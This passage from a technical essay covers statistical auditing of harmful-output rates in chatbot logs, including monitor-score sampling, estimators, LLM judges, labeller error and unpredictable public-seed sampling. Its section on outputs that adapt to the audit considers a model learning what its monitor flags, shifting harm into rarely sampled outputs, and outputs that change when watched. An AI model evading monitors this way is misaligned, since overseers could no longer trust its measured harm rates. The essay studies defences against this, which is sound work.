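In the example, that error is hard to detect. Neyman's allocation puts 485 labels in the low band. At the one-month break-even rate of 0.25%, those labels contain about 1.2 harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.1 if the monitor is right. An auditor who treated a single harmful output as a warning would have a 9% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing the error. Requiring two would nearly eliminate false alarms but raise the chance of missing the error to 66%.

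The problem remains after a year of labelling, because the break-even rate falls as labels accumulate. With 5,820 low-band labels and a rate of 0.053%, an auditor who waited for four harmful outputs before flagging an error would detect it only 37% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. The test also requires the auditor to label the low band.

Lumley doesn't recommend choosing an estimator by a routine test of the model, because this can badly distort the distribution of the final estimate. A weighted average of the two estimates also fails to adapt when the model is only slightly wrong.

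### Robins and Ritov's example

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov showed that a model can fail completely if it ignores the inclusion probabilities. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a simple version. Suppose half of the outputs in a log have a 3/4 chance of being labelled and half have a 1/4 chance, in a pattern so irregular that one output's features give no clue about another's label. The harm could follow either of two patterns:

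- Every output has a 5/8 chance of being harmful, so the harm rate is 5/8.
- Each output's chance of being harmful equals its inclusion probability, so the harm rate is 1/2.

In the second case, three-quarters of the labelled outputs come from the half with the higher inclusion probability. The harmful share of the labelled outputs is therefore 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, the same as in the first case. Anyone who ignores the inclusion probabilities can't tell the two cases apart, however many labels they have. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate averages 5/8 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

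Bayesian statistics has a problem here because the inclusion probabilities (each output's chance of being selected for labelling) drop out of the analysis. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible patterns of harm, and updates it using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels under each pattern. The known inclusion probabilities multiply every likelihood by the same constant, so they cancel. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a case with 1,000 observations and perhaps 100,000 features, where the labels provide no information about most combinations of features. Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that doesn't use the inclusion probabilities can't be uniformly consistent, meaning no sample size can guarantee a result close to the truth for every possible pattern of harm.

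Robins and Wasserman were answering the economist Christopher Sims, who had proposed Bayesian solutions. One replaces each observation with its weighted value and discards the original data. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, as does a prior that depends on the inclusion probabilities, but only because both imitate the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. They call this "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother. Another of Sims's solutions assumes that similar outputs have similar chances of harm. They reject this assumption when there are many features, because it would have to be so strong that it caused a large bias.

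Ritov and colleagues add that a prior designed to get the overall rate right can give wrong estimates of other quantities, such as the harm rate among outputs with high inclusion probabilities. But they also confirm that the Bayesian estimate is more precise than Horvitz-Thompson if the chance of harm varies smoothly with a few features.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) offers a different defence. The analyst can fit the Bayesian model without the inclusion probabilities, then use them to simulate new samples. The result is almost the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The paper's author probably wouldn't do this in practice, and has instead used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method models the rates of many groups as related and combines them using the groups' known sizes.

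Audits with score bands largely avoid the problem. The inclusion probability depends only on the score, so a model that gives each band its own rate already accounts for that probability. The danger is greater for a model that predicts harm from thousands of text features and leaves out the score.

An auditor can protect such a model by adding 1/π as a feature, a method that Robins and Wasserman credit to Scharfstein and colleagues (1999). Fitting an unweighted logistic regression with this feature makes the sum of (y − f)/π over the labelled outputs equal zero. The difference estimator uses that sum to correct the average prediction, so no correction is needed.

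The average prediction also stays between 0 and 100%, while a Horvitz-Thompson estimate may fall outside that range. In the three-band example, adding 1/π to the straight line gives three coefficients for three bands, so the fit reproduces each band's sample rate. This restores protection against a wrong line but loses the precision the line had provided, and the standard error rises from 0.073 back to 0.083 points.

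### When the labels train a monitor

Weights don't always help when a company uses the labels to train a monitor. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth trained models on deliberately chosen data points, with and without corrective weights. The weights helped a lot when the model was a straight line fitted to curved data, because the selection favoured unusual points.

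For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss, often without increasing its variance. But networks trained with the weights did about as well as those trained without them, or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low. Choosing difficult examples makes the training loss too high, so the two biases partly cancel, and removing only one can make the total bias larger.

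They measured both biases to check this. For the straight-line model, the overfitting bias was small compared with the selection bias. For the neural networks, it was about as large as the selection bias or larger, and in the opposite direction.

This is evidence against using the weights to train a flexible monitor, but not against using them to measure how often the monitor is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for evaluation, where overfitting to the labels no longer matters. They also expect weights to matter more on highly imbalanced data, which would include a log with few harmful outputs.

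### Limiting how wrong a judge can be

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) add assumptions about the monitor's error rates instead of about the harm rate of a band. They combine a small set of human labels with many verdicts from a language-model judge to jointly estimate the failure rate of the model under test, the judge's recall, and the judge's false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable outputs it flags). They choose the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

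Without further restrictions, this has the same large-sample variance as tuned prediction-powered inference. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict the judge's recall and false-alarm rate to ranges that they calculate from the human labels. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value under a uniform prior. Fewer labels give wider ranges and therefore a weaker restriction.

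In tests on toxic comments and potentially unsafe replies from a language model, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods. A version that grouped the data by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 23% on the comments and over 30% on the replies. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also analysed a simpler version in which the user fixes the judge's error rates in advance. If those rates are slightly wrong, the estimate has a bias that remains as the data grow, while the advantage in variance shrinks. Unrestricted estimation becomes more accurate at a sample size of roughly

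(reduction in variance × sample size) / bias².

The product in the numerator stays roughly constant as the sample grows, so halving the bias quadruples the sample size at which the restriction stops helping.

When failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters most. If the example's monitor flags the whole high band, its recall is 73.5% and its false-alarm rate is 0.70%. If the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.60% instead, the estimated harm rate rises by about 0.14 percentage points, a third of the true rate. Assuming a recall 10 percentage points too low raises the estimate by only about 0.065 points.

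The data-based ranges would probably help little in this example. A uniform audit of 1,000 labels would contain about seven false alarms, giving a range for the false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.1%. Even if the auditor knew the recall exactly, the harm rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%. A narrower range would require more labels or information from outside the audit, such as the judge's record on similar outputs. Using that record assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new log.

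### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could compare the two approaches by simulating many audits of a log in which they know every label. The tax-audit study did this and found the lowest overall errors for model-based estimates, but about half of its random audits found unpaid tax, so it did not test rare outcomes. A fair test for rare harms would need a log of perhaps a million outputs, labelled by a strong language model, with people checking a sample of the labels. It would also need to include harms that the monitor scores near zero, and to measure mean squared error for both single audits and yearly averages.

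A company can also compare the weighted estimate with the one from the unweighted line on its own log, using the same labels for both, provided it keeps drawing labels from every band at known probabilities. If the line is right, the yearly averages of the two estimates should typically differ by about 0.012 points. If the low band's rate is 0.2%, the average gap is about 0.104 points.

Stopping low-band labelling would require stronger evidence. To stop for one month, the auditor has to rule out a low-band rate above 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 randomly drawn outputs, all labelled harmless. To stop for a year, the auditor has to rule out a rate above 0.053%, which takes about 5,650 such outputs, almost as many as Neyman's allocation would label from the low band in that year. Even if the monitor is right, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of those 5,650 outputs is harmful,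 and the auditor would then need more labels.

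## Error bars when harmful outputs are rare

Sampling every band gives an auditor an unbiased estimate, but the error bar can still be badly wrong. Under Neyman's allocation, the 485 labels from the example's low band include no harmful outputs in 91% of months if the monitor is right about the band's harm rate, and in 38% of months if the true rate is ten times higher.

The usual formula estimates a band's variance from its share of harmful labels. When that share is zero, the estimated variance is also zero, as if the auditor had checked all 900,000 outputs. In a typical month when this happens, the auditor would report a harm rate of 0.39% with a standard error of 0.060 percentage points, although the true standard error is 0.083. The 95% interval would be 0.27% to 0.51%. If the low band is ten times worse, the true rate is 0.57%, which is outside that interval.

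In other months, the labels include one harmful low-band output. It stands for about 1,856 outputs and adds 0.186 percentage points to the estimate, nearly half the true rate. The estimated standard error rises to 0.195 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.19% to 0.96%. Over many audits, the interval contains the true rate about 90% of the time if the scores are right, but about 70% if the low band has ten times as many harmful outputs as the scores predict.

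The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample, doesn't fix this, because redrawing from 485 harmless labels always gives 485 harmless labels. Election and financial auditors face the same problem. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that the errors they look for are typically zero or small but can be large, which can make standard approximations very inaccurate.

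### What finding nothing proves

Lawyers who search millions of documents for a court case have to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. In an example from Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so its recall is 25%. If the lawyers check 100 documents from each group, there is about a 5% chance that they find nothing relevant among those left behind and estimate the recall at 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches this way have an incentive to check fewer documents; a company that audits its own chatbot has the same incentive.

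An exact limit avoids the problem. If a share p of the low band is harmful, the chance that 485 outputs drawn at random from it are all harmless is (1 − p)^485. That chance falls to 5% at p = 0.62%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the band's harm rate is at most 0.62%. This limit is 31 times the monitor's figure. At that rate, the low band alone would contribute 0.55 percentage points to the log's overall harm rate, which is more than the log's true rate.

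A company that reports "no harmful outputs among 485 low-risk ones" has therefore shown only that fewer than about one in 160 low-risk outputs is harmful. It should publish that limit and the number of labels along with the zero count.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to samples that do contain harmful outputs. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is, and usually higher. For samples of 20, Webber found that its coverage averaged 97.7%. The usual normal interval averaged 85.1%, and its coverage fell close to zero at extreme rates.

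For estimating recall, Webber recommends a Bayesian interval whose coverage is close to 95% when averaged over many possible rates. The same kind of prior would give the low band an upper limit of about 0.40% instead of 0.62%. But if the true rate were 0.5%, all 485 labels would be harmless 8.8% of the time, and the auditor would report a limit below the true rate. Coverage that holds only on average is reasonable for routine monitoring, but a safety claim about one band needs the exact limit.

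The auditor can get a valid upper limit for the whole log by calculating a limit for each band, allowing each a third of the 5% error, and weighting the limits by band size. Suppose the labels include 52 harmful outputs in the high band, 3 in the middle and none in the low. The band limits are then 38%, 2.7% and 0.84%, which give 1.4% for the log. That is more than three times the true rate, partly because the method allows for all three bands being at their upper limits at once. The auditor can compute a tighter limit by testing each possible harm rate for the log against every combination of band rates that would produce it.

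### Effective sample size and its blind spot

The effective sample size, which Pinterest uses to check for extreme weights, can mislead an auditor. When each output counts once, the formula is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Under Neyman's allocation, 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as one from about 5,900 uniformly drawn labels. Yet their effective sample size is only about 590, as if uneven sampling had wasted 410 of them. The formula for effective sample size doesn't use the harm labels. It measures the precision lost to unequal weights when harm is unrelated to the weights, but a monitor is meant to give harmful outputs small weights.

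For the same reason, the effective sample size can't reveal a failing monitor. It stays at 590 if the low band becomes ten times worse, and it barely moved in Pinterest's drift test. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the number of violating items in the sample.

Applying the formula to only the harmful outputs found gives a more relevant number. The standard error, as a fraction of the harm rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of this number. But the number is largest, implying the smallest error, when the auditor has learned least about the low band. It is about 37 when all the low-band labels are harmless and about 9 when one is harmful.

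### Trimming large weights

Some auditors cap large weights so that no single output dominates the estimate. Suppose the auditor in the example counts each harmful low-band output as 500 instead of 1,856. If the scores are right, the estimate is too low by 0.013 points on average, and the root mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.063 points.

If the low band is ten times worse, the trimmed estimate averages 0.44% when the truth is 0.57%. Its error in a single month is still smaller than the untrimmed estimate's, at 0.153 percentage points against 0.192. When the estimates are averaged over a year, its error is larger, at 0.133 points against 0.055, because averaging does not remove the bias from trimming. Trimming also narrows the reported interval, which does not account for that bias. An auditor who trims should also report the untrimmed estimate.

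### Intervals that allow early stopping

The exact limit assumes that the auditor chose the number of labels in advance. Suppose they want to show that the low band's rate is below 0.2%, which takes 1,500 labels if all the outputs are harmless. If one is harmful, they extend the sample to 2,400. If they then find a second harmful output, they extend it to 3,150. Each check would be valid alone, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving a band whose rate is 0.2%, but using all three raises that chance to about 9%.

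A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any time. One way to build such a sequence uses imaginary bets. To test the claim that a share m of the low band is harmful, a gambler starts with $1 and bets before each label that the output will be harmless. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore reject any m against which the gambler reaches $20.

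If the gambler stakes everything each time, each harmless output multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m), but the first harmful output leaves nothing. After 485 harmless outputs, the gambler has reached $20 against every m above 0.62%, the same limit as before. Staking half each time gives a weaker limit of 1.2%, but the gambler loses only half the money on a harmful output.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

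Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, use such bets to check company accounts. An AI system predicts how far each transaction is misstated, but nobody knows how accurate it is on a new company's books. The auditor wants to know what share of the total reported value is wrong, and must check transactions by hand. The method works as follows:

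1. Draw a transaction from those not yet checked, with probability proportional to its reported value.
2. Check it and record what fraction of its value is misstated.
3. For each possible total misstatement, from 0% to 100%, update the money of a gambler betting against that figure. The size of a bet can depend only on earlier results.
4. Reject every figure against which the gambler has reached $20.
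5. Also reject figures that are now impossible. The total can't be less than the misstatement already found, or more than that amount plus the value of all unchecked transactions.
6. Stop when the remaining range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points.

Suppose the gambler bets against a total misstatement of 10%, with a stake that earns 10% on each correct transaction. After 32 correct transactions in a row, $1 has grown to $21, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the total misstatement is 10%.

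In simulations with a few large transactions and many small ones, or the reverse, drawing transactions by value required far fewer checks than drawing them uniformly. Uniform draws without step 5 required checking every transaction. Shekhar and colleagues also tested the method on house sales with artificial misstatements, where drawing by value again did much better.

The method uses the AI predictions in two ways. If every prediction is known to be within, say, 10% of the true misstatement, the auditor can draw items in proportion to value times prediction. Otherwise, the auditor draws items in proportion to value alone and uses the predictions to reduce the noise in each result, much as the difference estimator does. Earlier checks determine how much the method relies on the predictions. The auditor needed many fewer checks when the predictions correlated strongly with the true errors,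 and the method made little use of them otherwise.

Only the second way suits a harm audit. Labels are 0 or 1, so only a nearly perfect monitor could score within 10% of every label. Drawing by value doesn't help either if each output counts once, because every output then has the same value, though it would help a company that counts views. The target range would also have to be much narrower than 5 percentage points, which is twelve times the example's harm rate.

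Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, designed confidence sequences for an audit closer to the one in the example. To find the best of several AI systems, a language model scores every output, people label some, and a difference estimator combines the two. In simulations with four systems whose success rates ranged from 40% to 70%, the intervals contained the true values more than 98% of the time, against a target of 95%. Using a version of Neyman's allocation to choose which outputs to label improved efficiency by 48% over uniform auditing.

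Success rates of 40–70% are far from rare, and the intervals widen as the smallest inclusion probability shrinks. One term in their width formula is

0.9 × log(10.4/0.05) / (smallest inclusion probability × number of scored outputs),

for a single system and 95% confidence. Under Neyman's allocation in the example, this term alone adds 0.89 points on each side of the estimate, more than twice the harm rate. Such an interval is valid, but at 1,000 labels it would tell the company very little.

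### When the labellers are wrong

All of these intervals assume that the human labels are correct. Labellers' mistakes distort the rate in the same way as a classifier's. If labellers call a share r of harmful outputs and a share f of harmless ones harmful, the audit measures rθ + f(1 − θ) on average, where θ is the true harm rate. The bias is therefore

f(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ.

False positives again matter more than misses. A labeller who catches every harm but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs raises the estimated rate by about 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of the example's rate. Missing a tenth of the harms lowers it by only 0.04 points.

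Uneven sampling makes false positives even more damaging. At f = 0.1%, labellers would call about 900 harmless low-band outputs harmful if they labelled them all, five times the 180 that are actually harmful. An audit would contain at least one such mistake 38% of the time, and each mistake adds 0.186 points to the estimate. The standard error nearly doubles, from 0.083 to 0.154 points.

Solving the first expression for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to adjust for errors in screening tests:

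θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

If r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the audit measures 0.467% on average, and the correction recovers 0.408%. But the auditor has to estimate r and f by having experts recheck some labels. A check of 1,000 harmless outputs would estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 points, as large as the bias the correction is meant to remove. Dobi and colleagues therefore devote most of their validation budget to harmless outputs. They apply the correction only when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

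The correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a labeller flags 30% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, the correction divides by r − f = 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by five.

When the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, replaced such results with zero. Its false-positive rate of 3.2% came from three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study redrew the error rates as well as the data when calculating its intervals. Without such an interval, a corrected rate of zero would be as misleading as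 finding no harmful outputs in a sample, because the true rate could still be above zero.

The correction can't help when a labeller reports nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language models as judges of AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the outputs independently. The exact limit also weakens when human labellers, even careful ones, miss harms. If they catch 80% of harms, 485 labels with no reported harm show only that the low band's rate is below 0.77%, not 0.62%.

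### How often labellers disagree

Even the clinicians in OpenAI's mental-health study often disagreed, but an agreement figure alone isn't enough to work out how much the harm rate depends on the labeller. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate this. Two people judged whether 1,050 replies from seven language models complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6% of the replies, but one labelled 161 harmful (15.3%) and the other 103 (9.8%). The gap between these rates is about five times the standard error that the usual formula gives for either one.

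These totals imply that the first person flagged 68 replies that the second did not, and the second flagged 10 that the first did not. If the second person was right every time, the first had a false-positive rate of 7.2%. If the first was right every time, the second missed 42% of the harmful replies. The sample had a much higher share of harmful replies than the full collection of 41,944, of which a language-model judge called 3.7% harmful. Labellers would therefore probably make fewer false positives on ordinary traffic.

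Disagreement is greater on borderline cases:

- In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual people matched the dataset's label for 72.6% of AI replies that its creators had deliberately placed near the line between safe and unsafe.
- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Agreement between labellers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mishra and colleagues' two labellers scored 0.66.
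- *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in a safety dataset. It expects people to disagree more.

None of these studies measures the figure that matters most for a rare harm, the false-positive rate on ordinary low-risk outputs. Showing that this rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 outputs known to be harmless, with no false positives among them.

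Having other people recheck every output labelled harmful is cheaper, because there are only about 57 a month under Neyman's allocation. Pinterest's tests suggest that extra reviewers help. A majority vote of three lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another compared with a single reviewer, and caught about 3 points more of the violations. Those figures come from test sets, where single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of harmless items in the first area. Rechecking can't remove mistakes that all the reviewers share or settle disagreements about what counts as harmful. To deal with those disagreements, the company has to write a more precise definition or report how much the rate changes under each reading.

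### What it costs to certify the low band

To certify the low band, the auditor chooses the highest harm rate they would accept and labels enough outputs to rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. With the smallest such sample, the band passes only if none of the labelled outputs are harmful, so a band with an acceptable harm rate will often fail. A larger sample can allow a few harmful outputs. The table gives the number of labels for each plan and the chance that the band passes if its true rate is 0.02%, as the monitor's scores imply.

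| Low-band rate to rule out | Contribution to the log's harm rate | Labels, none harmful | Chance of passing | Labels, a few harmful allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18 points | 1,500 | 74% | 2,400 (up to 1) | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 points | 3,000 | 55% | 6,300 (up to 2) | 87% |
| 0.05% | 0.045 points | 6,000 | 30% | 26,300 (up to 7) | 84% |

A monthly budget of 1,000 labels can't achieve any of these in one month, even if the auditor uses every label on the low band. Neyman's allocation gives the low band 485 labels a month, so the 2,400-label plan would take five months and the 6,300-label plan thirteen. Pooling labels across months only works if the band's rate stays stable, and the auditor must choose the plan before seeing any labels.

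I would treat 6,300 labels as the practical minimum for claiming that the low band adds little to the example's harm rate, since 0.09 points is already more than a fifth of that rate. If labellers miss a fifth of harmful outputs, the same claim requires about 7,900 labels. If they wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs and nobody rechecks those flags, a band that should pass has only a 2% chance of passing.

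## When outputs adapt to the audit

So far, we have assumed that the monitor's errors are accidental. But people who misuse a chatbot may learn what its monitor notices, and a model may learn in training which outputs score badly. Either could shift harm to outputs that the auditor rarely samples.

The Horvitz-Thompson and difference estimators stay unbiased even against an opponent who knows every inclusion probability, as long as every output has some chance of being sampled and the auditor draws the sample at random after the outputs are final. The proofs hold for any fixed labels, including those chosen by an opponent who couldn't predict the draw. But an opponent can still make the estimates much less precise.

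### Moving the harm to the low band

Suppose an opponent moves the example's 3,000 harmful outputs from the high band into the low band. The log still contains 4,080 harmful outputs, but 3,180 are now in the low band, 900 in the middle and none in the high band. The auditor has 1,000 labels and plans the sample using the old rates.

| Rule | Harmful outputs found | Standard error (points) | Variance, uniform = 1 | Chance of finding no low-band harm |
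|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.1 | 0.202 | 1 | 4% |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 4.6 | 0.212 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Neyman allocation | 5.1 | 0.248 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Square root | 5.0 | 0.252 | 1.6 | 19% |
| By risk | 2.4 | 0.808 | 16 | 86% |
| Riskiest first | 0 | none for the whole log | – | 100% |

About six in seven audits by risk find no low-band harm. Their estimates come entirely from the middle band and average 0.09%, less than a quarter of the true rate. The remaining audits give estimates above 2%.

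Adding the monitor's predictions doesn't help, because the monitor scores the moved harms near zero. Model-based estimates also become biased. An auditor who trusted the monitor's scores in the low band would report about 0.11%. The unweighted estimate from the earlier comparison would converge to about 0.52%, however many labels the auditor collected.

An auditor would notice such a crude move, because they should find about 52 harmful outputs in the high band under Neyman's allocation and would find none. Extra harm in the low band alone would not cause this shortfall.

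### Why uniform sampling is the best guard

Suppose an opponent can place K harmful outputs anywhere in the log and knows the inclusion probabilities. With independent draws, the Horvitz-Thompson variance is

(1/N²) × (Σ 1/π − K), summed over the K harmful outputs.

The opponent does the most damage by choosing the K outputs with the largest 1/π. The average of 1/π over these outputs is at least its average over the whole log, which is at least N/n because 1/π is convex and the probabilities add up to n. The opponent can therefore always force a variance of at least K(N/n − 1)/N². Uniform sampling gives exactly this variance wherever the harm is, so no other rule has a better worst case.

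Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, prove a more general result that covers every unbiased estimator. They assume the statistician knows only a range for each unit's value. The design with the smallest worst-case error then draws units independently, with probabilities proportional to the widths of their ranges. A harm label can be 0 or 1 whatever the output's score, so all outputs have the same range and the same probability of being sampled. If the auditor instead counted views of harmful outputs, an output with ten times as many views would have a range ten times as wide and should be ten times as likely to be sampled.

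Aronow and Lopatto's estimator is a poor choice for rare harms, though. It is a difference estimator that predicts 1/2 for every output, which protects against logs where most outputs are harmful. In the example, its standard error would be 1.58 percentage points, nearly four times the harm rate. An older theorem, from Bickel and Lehmann's *A Minimax Property of the Sample Mean in Finite Populations* (1981), fits rare harms better. It shows that the ordinary sample average has the smallest worst-case squared error when the sample is a simple random one and there is a known upper limit on how much the values vary.

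Uniform sampling protects against an opponent who moves harms between bands, but if nobody moves any, its variance is more than five times that of Neyman's allocation. The opponent would have to move about 1,860 of the 3,000 high-band harms into the low band before Neyman's allocation did worse than uniform sampling, and about 2,640 before the half-and-half mixture did. The floor also limits the damage from any placement, as shown earlier. The mixture therefore still seems the best default, unless the auditor expects opponents who can move nearly all the harm.

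### What can bias the estimate

Other failures affect the estimate's average as well as its spread. The table shows which approaches each one affects.

| Failure | Horvitz-Thompson | Difference estimator | Unweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent can predict the draw | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Harmful outputs are missing from the log | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Some outputs have no chance of selection | Biased if any are harmful | Biased if their predictions are wrong on average | Biased if the model is wrong about them |
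| Outputs change when somebody is watching | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Labellers are misled or stop looking | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| The relation between scores and harm shifts | Less precise | Less precise | Biased |

Dropping the weights exposes the auditor to the last failure without protecting against any of the others. A good model can predict the labels of outputs that can't enter the sample, but the difference estimator uses such predictions too.

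### Draws that nobody can predict

Election officials already know how to draw an unpredictable sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. If that result is wrong, the audit has a preset minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 US states use the process and that Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026.

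Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties upload a list of their ballots and the machine's record of each vote on the tenth day after the election. Each file comes with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a number of at least 20 digits. Software uses this number, the seed, to choose which ballots to audit.

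The random seed that selects the audit sample must be generated after the results are published and the ballots are in a fixed order. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) explains that somebody who knew the seed before officials published the results would know which votes they could safely alter. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) points out that somebody who knew the seed before the ballots were in a fixed order could arrange for the selected ones to support a false result.

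A company can't publish private conversations, but it can publish a hash of its log. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes earlier proposals that combine such a commitment with a later number from a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. It notes that if the randomness is the auditor's own, outsiders can't check the selection. An AI audit could work as follows:

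1. Close the log and record each output's inclusion probability.
2. Publish a hash of the log and the probabilities.
3. Wait for a public random number that nobody could have known at step 2.
4. Use it, together with each output's identifier, to compute a number between 0 and 1 for that output.
5. Label the output if its number is below its inclusion probability.

This also prevents the company from redrawing the sample until it likes the result. A company that labelled five uniform samples from the example log and reported only the lowest estimate would have a 72% chance of reporting 0.2% or less, about half the true rate.

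A random sample can't reveal outputs that are missing from the log. If somebody deleted 1,000 of the 4,080 harmful outputs before the audit, a perfect audit would report a harmful rate of 0.308% on average. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists a known total number of ballots among the assumptions behind risk-limiting audits. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) recommends a separate check of how officials stored and counted the ballots, because a sample can't provide good evidence about the result without good evidence that the paper trail is complete. Colorado requires counties to keep their list of ballots independently of the voting system and to confirm that the totals match. A company could similarly compare the number of outputs in its log with billing records that a different team maintains.

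### Harmful outputs that arrive together

One attacker may produce hundreds of harmful outputs, and a technique that works may spread among users. Whether this makes the error bar wrong depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Applied to harm labels, Aronow and Lopatto's error formula gives a Horvitz-Thompson variance of

(1/N²) × (Σ (1 − π)/π + 2 × Σ (π₁₂/(π₁π₂) − 1)),

where the first sum covers the harmful outputs and the second covers every pair of them. The chance that both outputs in a pair enter the sample is π₁₂. If the auditor draws each output independently, π₁₂ equals π₁π₂ and the second sum is zero, no matter how closely the attackers coordinated.

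If the auditor draws whole conversations, outputs from the same conversation enter the sample together and the second sum can be large. Suppose the 4,080 harmful outputs fill 408 conversations of ten outputs each, and the auditor labels about 100 randomly chosen conversations. The standard error is then 0.64 percentage points. An auditor who treated the 1,000 labels as independent would calculate about 0.20 points, less than a third of the correct value.

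Model-based error bars have a similar problem even when the draws are independent. They usually treat each label as separate evidence about how features relate to harm, but a hundred outputs from one attack provide little more evidence than a few. A design-based error bar applies only to the log the auditor sampled. If one attacker produced a quarter of this month's harm, next month's rate could fall far outside this month's error bar.

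### Inspection games

An audit can also discourage people from causing harm, and then the best design depends on how they respond. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and somebody who may break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on public transport as a simple example. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the transport company €1.50. The table shows what each side gains or loses on one trip.

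| | Passenger pays | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company +€1.50, passenger −€3 | Company +€58.50, passenger −€60 |
| Company doesn't check | Company +€3, passenger −€3 | Company €0, passenger €0 |

If the company checked every trip, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money, but if it never checked, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both act at random. The company checks 5% of trips (the fare divided by the fine), so paying and not paying cost a passenger the same on average. Passengers travel without paying on 2.5% of trips (the cost of a check divided by the fine), so the fines exactly cover the cost of checking.

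In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus found that the city's figures roughly fitted the formula for how often to check. He suggests that the shortfall arose partly because regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before a check began, so the checks weren't random.

Avenhaus also considers treaties, where the inspector mainly wants to prevent violations. Somebody who gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one will comply if the chance of detection is above d/(b + d). If every labelled harm leads to a penalty for the user, the chance of detection for one output is its inclusion probability, π. The penalty then has to exceed the gain by a factor of

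(1 − π)/π,

which is also what a harmful output adds to the variance sum. The factor is 999 for a uniform sample of 1,000 labels. Under Neyman's allocation it is about 57 in the high band and 1,855 in the low band. An audit this small can hardly deter a single harmful request, but it could deter large-scale misuse. Somebody responsible for 1,000 harmful outputs in the low band would have a 42% chance of appearing in the sample under Neyman's allocation and a 63% chance under uniform sampling.

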